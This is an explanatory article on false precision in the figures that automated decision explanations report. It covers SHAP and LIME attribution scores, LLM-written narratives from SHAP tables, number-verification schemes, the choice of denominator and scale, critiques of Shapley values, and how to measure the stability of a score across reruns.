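# False precision in the numbers that model explanations report

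## Numbers in model explanations and what makes their precision false

Software that explains automated decisions often puts numbers in its explanations. For example, a bank's model scores a loan application, and a second program, using a template or a language model, writes a short text explaining the score. An applicant might read, "Your debt ratio accounts for 43.4% of this decision; your risk of default is 23.7%." False precision means stating a number more finely than its repeatability or its meaning justifies, and either of these percentages could be an example.

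The applicant and the bank are fictional, and so are the figures behind the sentence. The bank's model predicts the probability that a borrower will default. Its average prediction across all applicants is 0.150. Its prediction for this applicant is 0.237, and the explaining software has divided the difference among four input features:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.150 |
| Contribution of debt ratio | +0.062 |
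| Contribution of missed payments | +0.041 |
| Contribution of income | −0.028 |
| Contribution of account age | +0.012 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 0.237 |

The 23.7% is the model's prediction written as a percentage. The 43.4% is 0.062 divided by 0.143, the sum of the four contributions with the minus sign dropped. Other divisors are about as defensible and give quite different percentages.

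### Three kinds of number

The contributions in the table are attribution scores: each one is a number for how much one input feature contributed to one output.

Self-reported importance scores look much like other importance scores, but a language model produces them by rating, on request, how much each factor influenced an answer it has already given. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score between 0 and 1 for every factor. In its worked example, a model chooses between two job candidates, then gives 0.9 to the job requirements, 0.7 to one candidate's lateness and 0.1 to the candidates' race, gender and age. Such scores are faithful to the extent that they match what actually influenced the answer.

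Models also report probabilities. Some are predictions about the world, like the 23.7%, and others are stated confidence, the percentage chance a model gives that its own answer is right.

The wording of an explanation rarely shows what kind of number it reports. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that explains forecasts of household electricity use. One model makes the forecast, and SHAP software computes attribution scores for it. A language model then turns the forecast, the scores and the forecasting model's error statistics into at most six bullet points. A percentage in one of those bullets could come from any of these inputs or from the language model's own arithmetic.

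### SHAP values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a widely used way to compute attribution scores. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person. The calculation starts at the average and reveals that person's features one at a time, recording how far the prediction moves at each step. Because the size of each move depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

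For example, a smaller model with two features, debt ratio and missed payments, might have an average prediction of 0.10. Its prediction is 0.16 with only the debt ratio known, 0.12 with only the missed payments known, and 0.24 with both known. The debt ratio raises the prediction by 0.06 if it is added first and by 0.12 if it is added second. The debt ratio's SHAP value is the average of these, 0.09. Missed payments raise the prediction by 0.02 or 0.08, so their SHAP value is 0.05. The two SHAP values add up to 0.14, exactly the difference between 0.10 and 0.24.

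For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the average prediction for someone about whom one knows only the features in *S*. The square bracket is the change that feature *i* brings when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With four features it equals 1/4 when *S* is empty or holds all three of the others, and 1/12 for each of the six groups in between.

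The contributions always add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

with φ₀ the average prediction. In the loan example, 0.150 + 0.062 + 0.041 − 0.028 + 0.012 = 0.237. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

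The name "local accuracy" is misleading, because the contributions add up to the right total even when individual ones are wrong. If the software had given 0.072 to the debt ratio and 0.031 to missed payments, the total would still be 0.237. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in the same paper, imposes the sum as a constraint on its fit, so a total that matches to the last digit doesn't show that any single contribution is correct.

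Exact calculation often takes too much computation. Four features form 16 groups, but thirty form more than a billion, so general-purpose SHAP software estimates from a sample of the groups. Models made of decision trees are an exception, because there is a fast exact method for them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so *f(S)* has to be approximated too. A common approximation replaces the missing inputs with other people's values and averages the results, which treats the features as independent. Debt ratio and income are not independent, since the ratio has income in its denominator.

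### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP and works differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any model without looking inside. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that simple model are the attribution scores. In symbols, the fit minimises

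$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

where *f* is the original model, *g* the simple one, *z* an altered copy, *z′* its simplified description, and *D* the distance from the original input *x*. Somebody has to choose the width σ, the number of copies, and a limit on how many features the simple model may use. None of these settings is a fact about the applicant, and each can change the scores.

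Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because it gives distant copies little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME scores also need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights and penalties, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not recover Shapley values. So a 0.062 from LIME and a 0.062 from SHAP are different quantities.

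### Accuracy, precision and stability

Suppose a bag holds exactly 500 g of flour. If a kitchen scale reads 520, 521 and 520 g in three tries, it is precise but inaccurate, because the readings are close together but about 20 g too high. If it reads 480, 500 and 520 g, the average is right but the precision is poor. If it reads 500 g on the counter and 460 g on the table, it is unstable, because the surface should make no difference. A scale that shows 520.137 g instead of 520 g has three more digits but may be no more precise.

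Metrologists define these ideas formally. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value, and precision as the closeness of repeated measurements to one another under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, operators, instrument and place stay the same over a short time. Stability is closest to reproducibility, which is precision when some of those conditions change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) states that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify which conditions changed. Rerunning the SHAP calculation on a fresh random sample tests repeatability, while rerunning it after adding one dollar to the applicant's income tests stability. A claim that the score is stable likewise means little unless it specifies the change, here one dollar of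 income.

Accuracy is harder to assess, because an attribution score has no physical quantity to check it against. The full Shapley sum can serve as the true value for checking a sampled estimate, but further calculation can't settle whether the Shapley value is the right interpretation of "accounts for".

### Two forms of false precision

An explanation can report a number with more digits than its variation supports. If repeating the calculation gives the debt ratio a share anywhere from 40% to 47%, the ".4" in 43.4% is noise and the "3" is doubtful. More sampling may reduce the variation, or the writer can round the number.

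A number can also be falsely precise because the quantity it measures is poorly defined, and more sampling doesn't fix that. A language model might rate the debt ratio's importance at 0.43 every time anyone asks, yet nobody could say what the 0.43 measures. JCGM calls this problem definitional uncertainty, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the thing measured. No measurement of that thing can have a smaller uncertainty than this. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a factor's influence as the probability that the model's answer changes when somebody replaces that factor with an alternative. Under that definition, a person can test the 0.43 and find it wrong.

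"Accounts for 43.4% of this decision" is also falsely precise, even if every contribution is exact, because the contributions are parts of a difference between two probabilities and the decision is a yes or a no. Income's contribution went in the opposite direction but still counts in the total.

Reporting several digits is sometimes justified. "The model's output was 0.237" is an exact statement about a computer program, and an auditor who wants to rerun the program needs all three decimals. "Your risk of default is 23.7%" needs much more evidence because it is a claim about a person's future.

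Readers have reasons to take the digits at face value. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people talk about uncertainty. Speakers tend to round when exactness does not matter, and listeners take a round number like 50 as approximate and a number like 52 as exact. Rounding 52 to 50 is therefore usually fine, but reporting 50 as 52 can mislead. A program that prints the raw result of a calculation does not follow this convention. The paper warns that machines' numbers can imply more precision than is justified, and *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) found that even people who did not know what the numbers stood for placed unwarranted faith in them.

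### Terms for judging a probability and a reader's response

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from Ulmer and colleagues, a model is calibrated at confidence 0.45 if its answers at that level are right 45 times in 100 on average. If the loan model is calibrated, about 237 of every 1,000 applicants with a prediction of 0.237 will default. Calibration is a property of groups, since any one applicant either defaults or repays. A calibrated model can still be useless for telling applicants apart, as when 15% of all applicants default and the model gives everybody 0.150.

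The Brier score also rewards telling people apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, usually averaged over many cases. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.237 scores 0.056 if the applicant repays and 0.582 if the applicant defaults. If people like this applicant really default with frequency *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is

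$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

so the best policy is to state *q* itself. The formula also gives the price of rounding. With *q* at 0.237, the second term is 0.181 whatever anyone states, and writing 0.24 instead of 0.237 adds 0.000009. Zhang and colleagues apply the same squared error to self-reported importance scores, with the observed share of changed answers in place of the outcome.

Trust is what people say or feel about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of people deciding with AI advice, separates the two because a person can distrust a system and still rely on it. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final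 trials. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

When the advice is itself a number, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people shifted 32% to 48% of the way toward the advice on average, depending on how good the advisor seemed. *In human–machine trust, humans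 rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses Soll and Larrick's point that an average can hide a mixture of behaviors. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving three tenths of the way, or from three in ten people adopting the advice fully while the rest ignore it.

### The order of work

Someone who has to write a number like 43.4%, or judge one, can go through it in this order:

1. Trace the number to the calculation or the language model's reply that produced it, and work out what it is a quantity of. If nobody can do that, the later steps will not rescue it.
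2. Test it, by repeating the calculation and by making small changes that should not matter. For a probability, compare it with what happened.
3. Consider the reader: what decision the number feeds into, and how comfortable that person is with percentages.
4. Choose its form, which may be fewer digits, a range or plain words.
5. Try the wording on readers before it goes out.

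## Finding out where a number came from and what it measures

A number in an explanation is either a copy the software made from a calculation, a conversion that a programmer or the language model made from other numbers, or a figure the language model produced without any calculation. In the loan example, 23.7% is a copy of the model's output with the decimal point moved, and 43.4% is a conversion, because it does not appear in the table of contributions.

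To check a number, a person needs the table that the SHAP software computed, the prompt that the language model received, and the finished text. If the number is in the table, perhaps rounded, it is a copy. If simple arithmetic on the table reproduces it, it is probably a conversion. The match could be a coincidence, because a few contributions and several possible denominators yield many percentages. A person can test this by changing the debt-ratio contribution in the prompt and generating the text again. If the new text still contains 43.4%, the number did not come from the table. A number that the language model produced unaided is at best a self-reported importance score and needs separate tests.

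### From a SHAP table to a paragraph

Researchers call a text that a language model writes from attribution scores a narrative. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, generated narratives for people whom a model had turned down, using a pipeline with four steps:

1. A prediction model estimates the probability of a bad outcome, such as default.
2. SHAP software computes every feature's contribution. A program sorts the contributions by absolute size and keeps the top three.
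3. The program fills in a prompt with a description of the data, a short account of what SHAP values mean, the person's details next to the average for accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal, and the three SHAP values.
4. A language model turns the prompt into at most 250 words.

For one applicant in a set of German loan records from the 1970s, the resulting narrative gave a 70% likelihood of credit risk, above the 25% threshold. It listed the 48-month loan term as the main reason, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

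The prompt in this study forbids the language model to quote SHAP values. If one of these narratives contained "accounts for 43.4%", the model would have broken its instructions, either by calculating the figure by division or by inventing it.

Errors can enter at the third and fourth steps in several ways.

The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome the software explains. In a yes-or-no model, a value of +0.062 for default is −0.062 for repayment. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) avoided this ambiguity in *How good is my story?* by giving the language model the values for one outcome only. A language model can still reverse a correct sign, for example by writing that the applicant's income counted against her when its value for default was −0.028.

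A written explanation can rank the features in the wrong order of importance, or its wording can contradict the order it gives. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a narrative that listed four features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically".

The text can misstate a value in the person's data. In another narrative from He and Martens, a student's score for going out with friends was given as 5 instead of 4. The narrative also reversed one sign and swapped two ranks.

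The debt ratio's +0.062 means that it added 6.2 percentage points to the predicted risk. "Your debt ratio raised your risk by 6.2%" can also mean a relative increase of 6.2% in the average risk, from 15.0% to only 15.9%.

Prompt formatting can also add surplus digits. An example narrative from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reports a "55.00% probability" that a football team would win an award, and the two zeros probably come from how the program formatted the prompt. The researchers also had people write narratives to test whether software could match each one to the machine-written narrative about the same prediction. They asked the writers to avoid figures like 57.232% because such exact numbers would have revealed the match.

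### Checking narratives with a second model

Reading thousands of narratives against their tables is slow, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison. A second language model reads the finished narrative without seeing the SHAP table. For each feature, it records the rank and direction of effect that the text implies, and the person's value if the text gives one. A simple program then compares these records with the original table and calculates the share of correct ranks, signs and values, called rank accuracy, sign accuracy and value accuracy. "Value" here means the person's own data, such as a 48-month loan, not the SHAP score.

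They tested the checker before relying on it. First they shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, so that each would contain errors, and the checker flagged all 60. Then they ran it on 60 narratives written by people. It flagged eight, seven of which did contain a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, so it raised one false alarm in 53 correct narratives.

The four language models in the study each wrote about 60 narratives, 20 from each of three datasets. With a detailed prompt, average rank accuracy was 82% to 93%, depending on the model, and sign accuracy was 96% to 99%. With a minimal prompt and the same data, rank accuracy fell to 64% to 80% and sign accuracy to 77% to 92%. The human writers also made mistakes, and their rank accuracy was about 94% to 97%.

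In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the order and all the signs in the table before giving it to the language models. The models then had to explain, for example, that scoring more goals hurts a team's chances of an award. In 15% to 31% of cases, they wrote the original, sensible sign, which they had never been shown. This error is hard for a reader to catch because the false statement sounds more reasonable than the true one.

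Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency with real, unaltered tables. They took 100 people from each of four datasets (credit, employment and two on education) and had five language models write a narrative for each. These are the average accuracies when the prompt included personal attributes such as sex and age:

| Language model | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
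| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

Each percentage is based on roughly 1,200 features, so the difference between 72.5% and 72.8% for rank could easily be chance. The gaps in sign accuracy are much too large for that. In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 narratives. The two small models made this error on more than half of all favorable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all three top features were favorable, some models invented a problem, such as past difficulties at school for students who had never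 failed a class.

These errors also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men in the employment data had one to five years of experience. The researchers expect faithfulness to keep improving as models do, and the two most expensive models in the study already made few errors.

The checker itself makes mistakes. The researchers read 100 of its records by hand and found 94 fully correct. He and Martens found that vague adverbs cause much of the trouble. If a narrative calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", even a careful reader may not be able to rank them. When the researchers had five language models fill in the record and took a majority vote, false alarms became rarer but did not disappear. The checker also sometimes gave different results when run again on the same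 text.

A language model can correct the errors that an automatic check finds. In a test by He and Martens, the checker flagged 31 of 100 narratives, though they had deliberately chosen the worst of four batches, so 31% is not a typical error rate. They then sent each list of errors to a language model for correction. In the best setup, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing both jobs, the number of flagged narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one round of revision and to 3 after two. Adding another program to improve the flow of the text undid much of this, leaving 28 flagged narratives in one version and 25 in another. Its suggestions included grouping similar features together, which broke the order of importance.

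None of these studies tested a share of influence like 43.4%. They checked the order and direction of the contributions, the person's own data and, in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the predicted probability. The probability counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the model's output, so "23.0%" would have been accepted in the loan applicant's case. A bank that wants to print shares of influence has to add a check for them.

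### Proof-Carrying Numbers

The extraction check reconstructs what a text claims after the language model has written it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) instead proposes that the language model declare the source of each number as it writes. The paper's examples come from economic statistics.

The source data arrive as a list of claims, each with an identifier, a value and a unit. The language model puts each number it takes from the list inside a tag with the matching identifier. Before the text reaches the screen, a separate program looks up the identifier and compares the number with the value in the list. If they match, the program marks the number as verified. Otherwise, it adds a warning. Numbers without a tag get no mark. Because the program adds the marks, the language model cannot fake one by typing a check mark.

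What counts as a match depends on a rule that somebody sets in advance:

- **Exact:** the displayed value equals the source value.
- **Rounded:** the two values agree after rounding to a set number of decimals.
- **Alias:** the values agree after a permitted change of scale, such as thousands.
- **Tolerance:** the displayed value is close enough, and the text includes a word like "about".

The choice of rule affects false precision. In one of Solatorio's examples, the source gives the 2024 growth rate of the Philippine economy as 5.69201612823412%. The language model wrote 5.69%, and the display program, using the exact rule, added a warning. To get the mark, the model would have had to print all fourteen decimals. The rounded rule, as Solatorio defines it, can be too lenient because the program rounds both values before comparing them. With rounding to whole percentages, "24.4%" would match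 a source value of 23.7%, because both round to 24. A stricter version would round only the source value and require the text to show exactly that result.

The mark shows only that a number matches a stored value, not that the stored value or the sentence around the number is correct. If the bank stored the debt ratio's contribution as a claim, the 6.2 in "your debt ratio lowered your risk by 6.2 points" would pass even if the ratio had raised the risk, because the program checks the number but not the verb. Solatorio also warns that readers may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer, and that poor tagging leaves many correct numbers unmarked.

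The protocol does not yet cover ratios and other derived values, so 43.4% would appear without a mark. The bank could get around this by computing the share in advance and storing it as a separate claim, but a share calculated with any other denominator could then receive the same mark.

### Four percentages from one contribution

The debt ratio's contribution of +0.062 turns into a percentage only when somebody divides it by something. At least four denominators are reasonable:

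| Divide 0.062 by | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prediction | 0.237 | 26.2% |
| All contributions, ignoring signs | 0.143 | 43.4% |
| The upward contributions only | 0.115 | 53.9% |
| The net change from the average | 0.087 | 71.3% |

All four are correct to one decimal place, but the largest is 2.7 times the smallest, so the choice of denominator matters far more than the digit after the decimal point.

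Each version has a drawback. As a share of the prediction, the largest part (63.3%) is the average of 0.150, which has nothing to do with this applicant. Ignoring signs counts the income that helped her as part of what "accounts for" the result. Counting only upward contributions leaves income out. As shares of the net change, the debt ratio and missed payments together make up 118.4%, and income makes up −32.2%. These shares can also become very large when the net change is close to zero. If income's contribution had been −0.100 instead of −0.028, the net change would have been 0.015 and the debt ratio would have "accounted for" 413% of it.

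Leaving features out of the prompt also changes the percentage. If the bank's program passes on only the three largest contributions, as in the pipeline above, a language model that adds them up gets 0.131 instead of 0.143, and the debt ratio's share becomes 47.3%. A reader told that "your debt ratio accounts for 47.3% of this decision" couldn't tell that a fourth feature was missing.

The simplest solution is to avoid dividing to get a share. "Raised the model's estimate of your risk by 6.2 percentage points" needs no denominator, but it does need a starting point, which here is the average prediction. If a share is necessary, the writer should specify what it is a share of.

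### Log-odds and probabilities

Even the 6.2 points depend on the scale of the model's output. Many classifiers do their arithmetic in log-odds and convert to a probability at the end:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For many models that add up the outputs of successive decision trees, SHAP software explains the log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities. The contributions it reports then add up to the log-odds, so they are not percentage points. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, for example, and a probability of 0.150 has log-odds of −1.73.

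The two-feature model from the first section shows how a SHAP value depends on the scale. The model predicted 0.10 with nothing known, 0.16 with only the debt ratio, 0.12 with only missed payments and 0.24 with both. On the probability scale, the debt ratio's SHAP value was 0.09. Suppose each prediction comes from a single run of the model, with one reference applicant's data filling the gaps. This matters because converting an average over many people to log-odds would not give the average log-odds. The four log-odds are then −2.20, −1.66, −1.99 and −1.15. The debt ratio adds 0.54 when it comes first and 0.84 when it comes second, so its SHAP value on the log-odds scale is the average, 0.69.

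A program that multiplies this by 100 would report that the debt ratio added 69 percentage points to the risk, although the risk rose by only 14 points in total. The debt ratio makes up 64.3% of the change in probability but 66.0% of the change in log-odds, which is another reason to distrust the decimal.

A log-odds contribution has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. An increase of 0.5 raises a probability of 2% to 3.3%, one of 15% to 22.5%, and one of 50% to 62.2%. So before giving a SHAP value a unit, a person should find out which output the software explained. They can quickly check by adding the average output and all the contributions. The contributions are on the probability scale if the sum equals the predicted probability, and they are not if the sum is negative or greater than 1.

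### When an exact Shapley value misleads

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue in *Explainability is Not a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that Shapley values can be misleading even when the software calculates them perfectly. The discussion so far has assumed that the SHAP table is correct, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues do after mentioning criticisms of SHAP.

One way to define importance uses logic. An abductive explanation is a smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a smallest possible set of features whose values one could change to get a different prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Taken together, the contrastive explanations always contain the same features as the abductive ones, so either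 kind identifies the same relevant features.

In one example, a college uses a small decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree has three features: whether the student is an honors student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts 1 for every honors student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban households, 7 for arts students from urban households, and 0 for everyone else.

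For an honors student from an urban household who studies sciences, the model predicts 1. Her honors status alone guarantees that prediction, whatever her household or field, so honors status is relevant and the other two features are irrelevant.

The Shapley calculation gives almost the reverse. It treats all twelve combinations of features as equally common, which makes the average prediction 1.417. Honors status always brings the prediction to 1, but the size of that step depends on what is already known:

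| Already known | Prediction before | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.417 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| Urban household | 1.667 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.500 | +0.500 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.500 | +0.500 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel exactly, so honors status gets a SHAP value of 0. Living in an urban household gets +0.083 and studying sciences gets −0.500. The three values add up to −0.417, the difference between 1 and 1.417, as they should. An explanation that converted them into shares of the total absolute contribution would read "your field of study accounts for 85.7% of this prediction". The calculation involves no sampling, so repeating it would give 85.7% every time.

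Marques-Silva and Huang then change the predictions for arts students without honors from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. The honors student's features and prediction stay the same, but her SHAP values become +0.278 for honors status, +0.028 for the urban household and −0.222 for sciences. Honors status moves from last place to first because the predictions for other students changed.

A defender of SHAP can accept this arithmetic. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and the average includes arts students with 4 and 7 activities. Learning that someone studies sciences rules those students out and greatly lowers the expected number. On this view, the −0.500 is correct as a statement about expectations, and the mistake is to read it as showing what would have changed the prediction. Sheh makes a similar practical point in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for insurance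 regulators, saying that SHAP is one way of estimating contributions, under its own assumptions, and that it is a bad idea to use a method that doesn't match what the user needs.

The critics answer that SHAP's supporters have promised more than this. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also by Huang and Marques-Silva, quotes the claim, from earlier work on Shapley explanations, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. The two sides mean different things by "no influence". In the Shapley axiom, a feature has no influence if adding it to any group of known features never changes the average prediction. Field of study does have influence by that definition, since it matters for students without honors. The critics judge influence by whether the feature matters for this student.

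The example depends on large numbers like 7 for a few students, but milder problems are common in yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all of these functions and found one such problem in more than 99% of them. None had the most extreme result, in which the only relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), a preliminary version of the article, has a yes-or-no tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute score of all four.

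The critics now want to repair Shapley values. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) attributes the fault to the theory behind the scores rather than to the software. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects the existing scores where rigor is essential but offers a corrected definition, and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents a replacement called nuSHAP. Logical explanations can take a great deal of computation, because they require proving that a set of features guarantees a prediction.

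An exact +0.062 lets the bank tell the applicant, "Compared with the average applicant, your debt ratio raised the model's estimate of your risk by 6.2 percentage points." It doesn't show that the debt ratio decided the outcome, or that a lower one would have changed it. To claim that the debt ratio decided the outcome, the bank has to hold it fixed, vary everything else, and find that the decision stays the same. To claim that a lower debt ratio would have changed the outcome, the bank has to run its model again with lower debt ratios and find that the decision changes.

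## Measuring how much an attribution score moves

Once the bank has traced the debt ratio's +0.062 to a SHAP calculation and confirmed that it is on the probability scale, the next step is to measure how far the score moves when something that should not affect it changes. The test has six parts, each of which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, to show what moved the score.

| Part | What changes | What stays the same |
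|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The random draws | Model, applicant, settings, pool of background data |
| Settings | The background data or the sampling settings | Model, applicant, encoding |
| Encoding | The form in which a feature reaches the model, such as exact age or age group | The model's parameters, the applicant's circumstances |
| Small input change | One input, slightly, with the prediction unchanged | Model, settings, random draws |
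| Retraining | The training data or the training seed | Applicant, type of model, explanation method |
| Method | SHAP, LIME or another explanation method | Model, applicant |

Background data are the records of other people that SHAP software uses to fill in missing inputs.

The rerun comes first because the other results are compared with it. If the debt ratio's score moves by about 0.009 between identical runs, a change of 0.005 after re-encoding a feature is no evidence that the encoding matters. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, calls this variation between identical runs a noise floor.

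Researchers developed most of these checks separately. As Patel recounts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and found that common methods did poorly on this test. In 2019, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* traced part of LIME's uncertainty to its random sampling. In 2021, Covert and Lee showed that Kernel SHAP's variance is too large to ignore at practical sample sizes, and Slack and colleagues proposed a way to attach intervals to attribution scores.

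### Rerunning the calculation

Each rerun uses a new random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. It is worth first running the software twice with the same seed to check that the results match. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the seed setting in Kernel SHAP did not control all the random draws when the software worked from a sample of the feature groups.

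The loan model has only four features, so the software can go through all 16 groups without sampling. But suppose it fills in missing inputs from 100 past applicants, whom it picks at random for each run. Five runs give the debt ratio scores of 0.056, 0.073, 0.062, 0.051 and 0.068. With *R* runs, the standard deviation and the standard error are

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\phi_r - \bar\phi)^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

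where φ_r is the score from run *r* and φ̄ is the average, here 0.062. The standard deviation is 0.009 and the standard error is 0.009/√5 = 0.004.

The standard deviation, 0.009, describes how far a single run tends to fall from the average, so it is the relevant figure if the bank prints the result of one run. If the bank prints the average of the five runs, the relevant figure is the standard error, 0.004, which describes how far that average tends to fall from the average of infinitely many runs.

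Five runs are enough to show that the score moves, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.005 to 0.025. With 20 runs and the same estimate, it narrows to 0.007 to 0.013.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same standard error formula to simulations with 50 repetitions each. The standard error of the rank correlation between estimated and true Shapley importance was typically 0.026 and reached 0.101, so the paper warns that even 50 repetitions do not resolve every small difference between methods.

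When the software does sample the feature groups, larger samples also reduce the noise. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the standard deviation of Kernel SHAP estimates falls with the square root of the number of sampled groups, so sampling four times as many groups halves it. In that paper's example, a formula based on the normal distribution already predicted the error very accurately with 256 samples. Resampling the groups from one run is another way to estimate the standard deviation. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) checks estimates of this kind against 300 reruns.

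### How often two features change places

An explanation often names the most important factor first, so the bank also needs to know how often the order changes. The debt ratio's 0.062 and the 0.041 for missed payments are 0.021 apart. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 0.009 and their errors are independent and roughly normal. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √(0.009² + 0.009²) = 0.0127, and the order changes when the difference falls below zero:

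$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.021}{0.0127}\right) = \Phi(-1.65) \approx 0.05$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. In about 5% of runs, missed payments would rank above the debt ratio. Two runs would rank them in different orders about 9% of the time. Averaging five runs would reduce the 5% to about 0.01%.

The errors in SHAP scores are not quite independent, because the scores have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. If that average barely moves between runs, an error that raises one score has to lower others. In the extreme case, any error that raises the debt ratio's score lowers the missed payments score by the same amount, and the swap rate is 12% instead of 5%. The bank can avoid assuming independence by recording the difference between the two scores in every run and using the standard deviation of that difference.

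The same applies to shares. If 0.009 of attribution shifts from missed payments to the debt ratio, the debt ratio's share of all contributions rises from 43.4% to 49.7%. If the same amount shifts the other way, the share falls to 37.1%. Calculating the share separately in every run shows how much it moves.

### Reruns on real credit data

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on four datasets, two of them about credit. For each person they did five runs, each with a new random sample of 100 background records, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The model and the person's data stayed the same.

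The results depended heavily on the dataset. These are the figures for FT-Transformer, a type of neural network for tabular data:

| | German loans (988 records) | Give Me Some Credit (45,000 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with different top features | 4.4% | 42.9% |
| People whose five runs did not all agree on the top feature | 8.1% | 67.7% |

On the second dataset, a more careful method of choosing the 100 records reduced the figure from 42.9% only to 32.0%. The researchers suggest that many features in this dataset have small, similar scores, so small errors reorder them, but they did not measure the gaps between scores for individual borrowers. In the same runs, a measure of the overall change in the scores showed almost nothing unusual, so someone who checked only that measure would have called these explanations stable.

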